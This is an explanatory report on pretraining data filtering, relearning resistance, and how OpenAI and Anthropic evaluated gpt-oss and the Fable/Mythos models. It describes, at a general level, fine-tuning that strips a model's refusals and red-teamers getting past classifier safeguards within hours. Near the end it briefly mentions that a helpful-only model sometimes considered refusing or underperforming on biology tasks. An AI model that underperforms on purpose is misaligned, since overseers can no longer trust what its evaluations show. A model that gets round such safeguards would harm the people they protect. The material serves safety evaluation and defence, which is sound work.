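No model withstood further training and a supplied passage together, probably because the training undid the circuit breaking and the passage supplied what the filter had left out. Someone with a copy of the weights can both train the model further and supply a passage. For an open model, filtering therefore limits what a person without source material can learn from it, but does much less against a person who has that material.

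### Leaving out words instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents either discards a long article because of one sensitive paragraph or keeps that paragraph in the training data. Even short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried filtering individual tokens.

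The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could afford to train would be too weak to show dangerous abilities. They tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology, the field closest to medicine. A small classifier identified the medical tokens using the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" can belong to virology or to computing. In one version, the model still received the medical tokens as input but was not trained to predict them. In the other, called removal, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never received them.

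The main measure is loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. In models with 521 million parameters, filtering tokens raised the loss on medical text as much as filtering documents did, but raised the loss on biology text less.

The largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams after token filtering. Their free-form answers to common health questions, one of which described bone cysts as a type of bacteria, were at least ten times less likely to be correct than without filtering.

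Rathi and Radford describe the effect of removal on these models as a 7,000-fold slowdown in training. They estimated that an ordinary model could reach the filtered model's loss on medical text with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing used to train the filtered model.

The amount of training text was proportional to each model's size, so the computing grows with the square of the number of parameters. One seven-thousandth of the computing would train a model of about 22 million parameters, so the filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with roughly 1/84 of its parameters. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold, which corresponds to an ordinary model of about 330 million parameters. The smallest model in the range described had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to come from extending a trend line and is best treated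 as approximate. It compares models trained from scratch and doesn't estimate what someone would spend to teach the filtered model medicine.

Researchers trained models on medical articles until their loss on other medical articles matched the ordinary model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method, needed the least training. A model pretrained with document filtering needed about 1.5 times as much, and one pretrained with token removal needed about 13 times as much.

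One objection to filtering is that a model may need to understand a subject to refuse it properly. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the ordinary model, but did not refuse noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removal model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Such a model refuses and also lacks the knowledge, but a tester who saw only its refusals could easily think it had the knowledge.

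### Cutting a subject out of chosen parameters

Every filter mislabels some text, and a large model may learn a lot from the few documents that slip through. Shilov and colleagues let the model read everything but control where it stores what it learns. They call the method selective gradient masking. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. They then treat the training text in three ways:

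- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved parameters.
- For some of the text labelled as harmless, the program switches the reserved parameters off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- The remaining text, which includes any unwanted text that the labels missed, trains the whole model in the normal way.

At the end, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero, which removes what the model stored there.

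The method tolerates wrong labels because, once the reserved parameters handle biology, even an unlabelled biology article mostly changes those parameters. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring how much different texts changed the two groups of parameters.

They also measured how much a model still learned of what the method was meant to remove. They trained it on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same fifth would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The leak became smaller as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

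For a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a weak filter that dropped the articles labelled as biology and a strict filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then trained each model on biology until its loss on biology articles matched that of a model trained on everything.

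| Model | Biology tokens needed to match the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model after RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

A model trained without the material shows how much training it takes to learn it for the first time. The RMU model needed about a seventh as much training as the strictly filtered model, so it must have kept much of its biology knowledge. The masked model had been trained on the biology but relearned it as slowly as a model that had not, which is good evidence that zeroing the parameters removed the knowledge. A small part of the delay may be due to the masked model being slightly worse at everything. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general loss, its later progress looked like that of the weakly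 filtered model.

The method makes training on general knowledge about 5% or 6% less efficient, but one training run gives the developer two models, one with knowledge of the subject for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

### Pushing against the subject during training

Leaving the material out does not stop someone from adding it later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the missing subject, again medicine, harder to learn. They trained models with up to 1.03 billion parameters, after removing the documents most related to medicine, up to 20% of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they ran one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text, making that text less probable.

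Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model. During pretraining, ordinary training between the gradient ascent steps repairs most of the damage, and the extra steps add only about 2% to the computing. At the largest size, general loss was almost the same as the ordinary model's. The effect of gradient ascent seems to depend on its timing. When Glarou and Jaggi applied it to a finished filtered model with 521 million parameters, the model needed only 1.06 times as much retraining as the filtered model alone. With gradient ascent during pretraining, it needed 13.5 times as much.

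To measure how much retraining each model needed, they trained it on medical articles from PubMed until its loss on other PubMed articles matched that of an ordinary model of the same size. They searched for the learning rate that got each model to that point fastest. The table gives the number of PubMed tokens needed, in millions.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with gradient ascent |
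|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, the model trained with gradient ascent needed about 20 times as much text as the model trained with filtering alone. Adding RMU afterwards increased the amount of text needed by only about half.

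The filtered model has not learned the subject, so if another model needs far more training to learn it, missing knowledge alone does not explain the difference. The filter removed about 99% of the medical documents, and a model can hardly know twenty times less medicine than one that has read almost none. Gradient ascent may have blocked the little that the filter let through, but most of the extra training must be due to something that makes the model slow to learn medicine. Glarou and Jaggi have not yet found the cause. They suggest checking whether the models differ in leftover knowledge or in how they organize medical and other knowledge.

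As with the hardened model in the invented virology example, the extra resistance does not mean the model knows less. The protection is also small in absolute terms. Each training step used about 41,000 tokens, so the model trained with gradient ascent reached the ordinary model's level after about 51 steps, and the filtered model reached it after two or three.

### How filtering can cost 0.1 million tokens and 305 million

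The studies counted different things as recovery, which explains much of the gap between two or three steps and the 10,000 steps that the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood.

| Missing subject | Parameters | Training after filtering | Test of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion | Withstood 305 million tokens | Answers to biology questions |
| Biology on Wikipedia | 254 million | 85–92 million tokens | Loss on Wikipedia's biology articles |
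| Medicine | 1.03 billion | 0.10 million tokens | Loss on PubMed articles |

In the medical study, the filtered model had very little to recover. Before any further training, its loss on PubMed articles was only 0.21 higher than the ordinary model's, so on average it gave the correct token about 81% of the probability that the ordinary model did. Both models had learned from educational web pages, so journal articles were probably somewhat unfamiliar to both. A few training steps on PubMed text could close the gap by teaching the filtered model how such articles are written, while teaching it hardly any medicine.

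The medical questions that Glarou and Jaggi asked at the same time support this reading. For the filtered model with 521 million parameters, the loss on the correct answers started 1.37 above the ordinary model's. By the time its PubMed loss had caught up, the gap on the answers was 1.54, and the filtered model was no better at medical questions than before. The 0.10 million tokens were therefore enough to match the ordinary model on PubMed text, but learning medicine takes many more.

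In the Wikipedia study, the filtered models had a much harder target to match. Biology made up about 137 million (3.7%) of the ordinary model's 3.7 billion training tokens, and the articles used for retraining and testing were of the same kind, so the ordinary model had already trained on the kind of text in the test. The strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens to catch up, about two-thirds of the biology text the ordinary model had read, as one would expect of a model learning the subject almost from the beginning.

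The retraining recipes differed too. Glarou and Jaggi picked the fastest learning rate for each model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues say they tuned their attacks but used one learning rate in all the runs they report. A faster recipe might have needed fewer than the 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues say any test of this kind gives only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave.

The 7,000-fold figure compares the computing used for whole training runs and involves no retraining, so it can't be compared with the retraining figures. Comparisons within a single study are safer, because every model is retrained to the same target. The filtered models needed 1.5 times as much retraining in one study, and about seven times as much in another, as models that had learned the subject and then gone through RMU.

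### Small models, stand-in subjects and facts

All of these models are small by current standards, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that theirs are not competitive with other open models of similar size. It is unclear how the results would change in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, judged by the loss on medical text. But they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in the prompt, which could reverse the trend.

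In the study by Glarou and Jaggi, the filtered model with 1.03 billion parameters was trained on nine times as much text as the one with 113 million, but needed slightly less PubMed text to catch up. As a share of the original training, the retraining needed fell more than tenfold. The more general training a developer gives a model, the less retraining someone else may need, in proportion, to add the missing subject.

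Medicine and Wikipedia biology are also easier to leave out than dangerous knowledge might be. A classifier can recognize a medical article by its vocabulary, and there are plenty of examples to train it on. However, Rathi and Radford report that Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* that filtering documents can suppress abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other studies all relied on stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, including the WMDP questions.

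The results concern knowledge more than skill. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier detects text about medicine, whereas an ideal filter would detect any text that makes a model better at medicine, some of which may not mention the subject. Skills such as programming or experimental planning could be harder to filter out, because a model can practise them on material that nobody would think to remove.

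Filtering also seems to work poorly on habits. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from the training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that they were not consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering can remove a precise fact because the fact comes from a small set of documents, but that a model can be rude or go along with a harmful request without such precise knowledge.

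A strong reasoner might also work out what its developers left out of its training data. But in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three models unlearn 20 classic algorithms, and there were nine that none of the models could reinvent without hints. Unlike models trained from the start without the material, these models had seen the algorithms before.

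## Released models and what their developers tested

A company about to release a model seldom has a matching one trained without the dangerous material, so it has to judge the model's abilities by testing it. The result depends on which version it tests, because the one customers use has gone through refusal training and may fail tasks that a retrained copy would do well.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

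In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which have about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how the company tried to make the larger model as dangerous as possible before releasing it. They note that makers of other open models had estimated the potential for harm from how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates describe only the model as released, and an attacker can retrain it.

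OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the released gpt-oss-120b gave safe replies 98% to 99% of the time when testers wrapped harmful requests in known tricks for getting past refusals. Wallace and colleagues further trained a near-final version with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying. Afterward, it refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks.

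One biology test asks for long answers about the stages of making a biological threat, and human experts score about 20% on it. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but by the end of the further training it scored higher than the experts. Some of the improvement came from biology the model learned during that training, but testing only the released version would not have shown that one round of training could raise its score above the experts'.

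Besides undoing the refusals, Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training in biology and cybersecurity. They acted as an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. They used the same reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, they trained the model to work with a web browser and gave it expert-made questions, including the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

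They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below the "High" level in its safety rules. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse biology questions, so refusals could not lower its scores.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, and the fine-tuned model scored about as well as o3 on average. But after a wider assessment that included experts probing the model by hand, SecureBio rated it below o3 in overall reliability and depth.

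Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The model's score on the professional exercises rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. Neither model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tests, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as misjudging time limits, struggling with its tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to bring out more skill, and none added more than four percentage points.

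Even here, the answer depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching a copy of a program for weaknesses on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give the public a more dangerous open model than it already had. It compared the fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and on most biology tests at least one of them came close. OpenAI had not fine-tuned these models, so the comparison probably understates how dangerous someone could make them and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. Correcting this would probably strengthen OpenAI's conclusion that the release would not significantly advance what open models can do in biology.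 A more serious problem is that a series of releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. Wallace and colleagues raise this themselves, and say developers should consider the total risk as well as the increase from each release.

### How much effort an outsider might make

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity even after this training. The company was trying to meet the inability argument's premise that the model fails even after testers fine-tune it. Few outsiders could match OpenAI's training methods, so the result is more convincing than the same test by a less experienced group.

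The conclusion still rests on a guess about what outsiders will do. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training data were small and covered only some of the relevant skills, and because they gave the model simple tools. OpenAI also describes its cyber scores as likely lower bounds, since better tools or methods could raise them substantially.

Three outside reviewers (SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined a draft of the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. One of these led to a new test built from 52 laboratory protocols that scientists had used but that were not available online, so the model could not have memorized them. OpenAI did not follow the advice to let the model choose among several attempts at each step on every test, because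 it had tried this on some tests and expected little improvement on the rest.

The most important gap is that OpenAI did not try putting the documents it had filtered out back through additional pretraining. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that many harmful abilities depend on knowledge more than reasoning, and that this step might have raised the scores further. Their imagined attacker could have paid for a lot of additional pretraining. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on graphics processors, or $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The worst case that OpenAI measured is therefore better evidence about suppressed abilities than about missing ones.

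### What developers say about their training data

OpenAI removed harmful text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data for gpt-oss, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also used only about half of the text from several biology collections. The model card's account of pretraining covers the filters in one sentence and does not give figures for how much they removed or missed.

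Wallace and colleagues checked whether halving the biology text in gpt-oss's training data had made a difference. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained on the full amount, after giving o4-mini the same training not to refuse requests. The two models did about equally well on general benchmarks, so the researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but it was not.

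They suggest that this could be good news, since an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology might not gain much quickly. But half of a large collection may be enough to learn the subject. That would fit the studies of models trained from the start without biology text, where the filters removed nearly all of it. The two models were also developed separately, so other differences between them may have made up for the missing text. Someone would have to train gpt-oss on the rest of the biology text to find out.

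Anthropic gives even less detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". The *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has almost the same sentence. Readers cannot tell from this description whether the classifiers remove hazardous virology or spam. O'Brien and colleagues, by comparison, published the share of documents their filters removed at each stage of training.

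Outsiders have too little information to predict which subjects a released model never learned. If it does badly on a virology test, they cannot check whether the developer left virology out of the training data, and if it does well, they cannot tell how much the filters missed.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

Developers of closed models sometimes acknowledge a dangerous ability and rely on safeguards. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High ability in biology. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

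Anthropic has made the separation explicit by releasing the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, but only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which has the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September.

The main cyber safeguard is a pair of classifiers that run alongside the model. A probe reads the model's activations on every request, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and the user gets a notice. Customers who use the model through an API get a refusal by default. That refusal comes from the classifiers, so it is no evidence of whether the model itself was willing to answer.

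Anthropic measured the model's cyber abilities on Mythos 5 with the safeguards off. The table compares it with Opus 4.8.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploit from known crashes in the Firefox browser | 88.4% of attempts | 8.8% |
| Memory-safety crash or worse in open-source software, without hints | 80.0% of targets | 61.5% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% of tasks | 78.1% |

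The UK AI Security Institute also tested early versions. In one simulated company network, the model completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. It failed to complete the attack on a similar network with basic defences, as had every other model the institute had tested. The institute judged it capable of attacking small company networks with weak security once it had access to them.

Anthropic claims that Fable 5 gives no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) goes further, saying that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning capabilities to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands over. Anthropic's results don't support the stronger claim. Opus 4.8 is far worse than Mythos 5 at turning a crash into a working exploit, but it is nearly as good at reproducing a known flaw.

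The evidence for this narrower claim is that the classifiers fired consistently on the cyber tests. On one set of hacking tasks, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns out of a maximum of 300. The stronger model had usually done some of the work by then, so someone who wanted only a short answer might have got it before the classifiers reacted.

### Testing the barrier

To test Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic chose offensive tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete. If attackers then failed to get Fable 5 to do a task, the company could attribute the failure to the safeguards rather than to a lack of skill. In an inability test, by contrast, testers first remove the refusals so that they can attribute failure to a lack of skill.

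Within a few hours, red-teamers at the AI Security Institute got past Fable 5's safeguards for single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but they could not reliably get it to finish a long one. These results were interim, and the institute warned against using these times to compare Fable 5's safeguards with other models'. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, and plans to update them if someone publishes a general way around them.

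Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, and relies on classifiers and security to prevent this. But it judges that the model cannot replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon.

The second claim is that the model lacks an ability, which Anthropic says is much less clear than it was for earlier models. The strongest evidence against the claim came from an exercise in which two-person teams, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, designed a way to protect crops from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. In support of the claim, expert testers found that Mythos 5 rarely had original ideas and often went along with plans whose flaws it had detected. Anthropic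 had no laboratory check on whether the model's biological designs would work.

In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialist teams did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The first exercise had six teams and the second had five, so chance could easily explain why the order changed. Anthropic again concluded that the model fell short of replacing scarce experts, and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version.

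All of these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the protections if it made a determined attempt, for instance by stealing the weights. It does not believe such states are making this a priority.

### Which version the developers tested

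Turning off the classifiers does not undo refusal training, so Anthropic has a third version, which it calls "helpful-only", with the safeguards against harmful answers removed. Experts used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 to probe its ability to help with weapons, as did the automated tests on known biological threats. Automated tests on designing new biological sequences used the final Mythos 5 because it had no tendency to refuse them.

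The helpful-only version still considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks. Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. It also expected the helpful-only version to have much the same dangerous abilities as the final model, but had not compared the two directly.

The labels in the September system card are harder to follow. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none, although the model keeps its refusal training. In the introduction to the risk evaluations, Anthropic states that they all used the final version of Mythos 5.1. A few pages later, it explains that refusals would have lowered the scores on several biology tests, so some of the figures come from an earlier helpful-only version. Readers who see only the introduction would attribute those figures to the wrong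 model.

The table sets out four claims from the two companies' documents and the version of the model behind each.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b rarely gives unsafe replies | Will not | The released model |
| gpt-oss-120b does not reach High in biology or cybersecurity, even if an attacker trains it further | Cannot | Versions that OpenAI trained to be as capable as possible |
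| Mythos 5 cannot replace the experts needed for a new biological or chemical weapon | Cannot | Helpful-only version with human experts; final Mythos 5 on automated tests |
| Fable 5 gives no more cyber help than Opus 4.8 | Is prevented from | Mythos 5 for its abilities; Fable 5 for the strength of the classifiers |

Regulators are also interested in this distinction. Under its compliance framework for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, Anthropic has outside evaluators test versions of its models with training against harmful answers, without it, or both. OpenAI says tests of open models should ideally cover the range of ways other people can modify them, including by fine-tuning.
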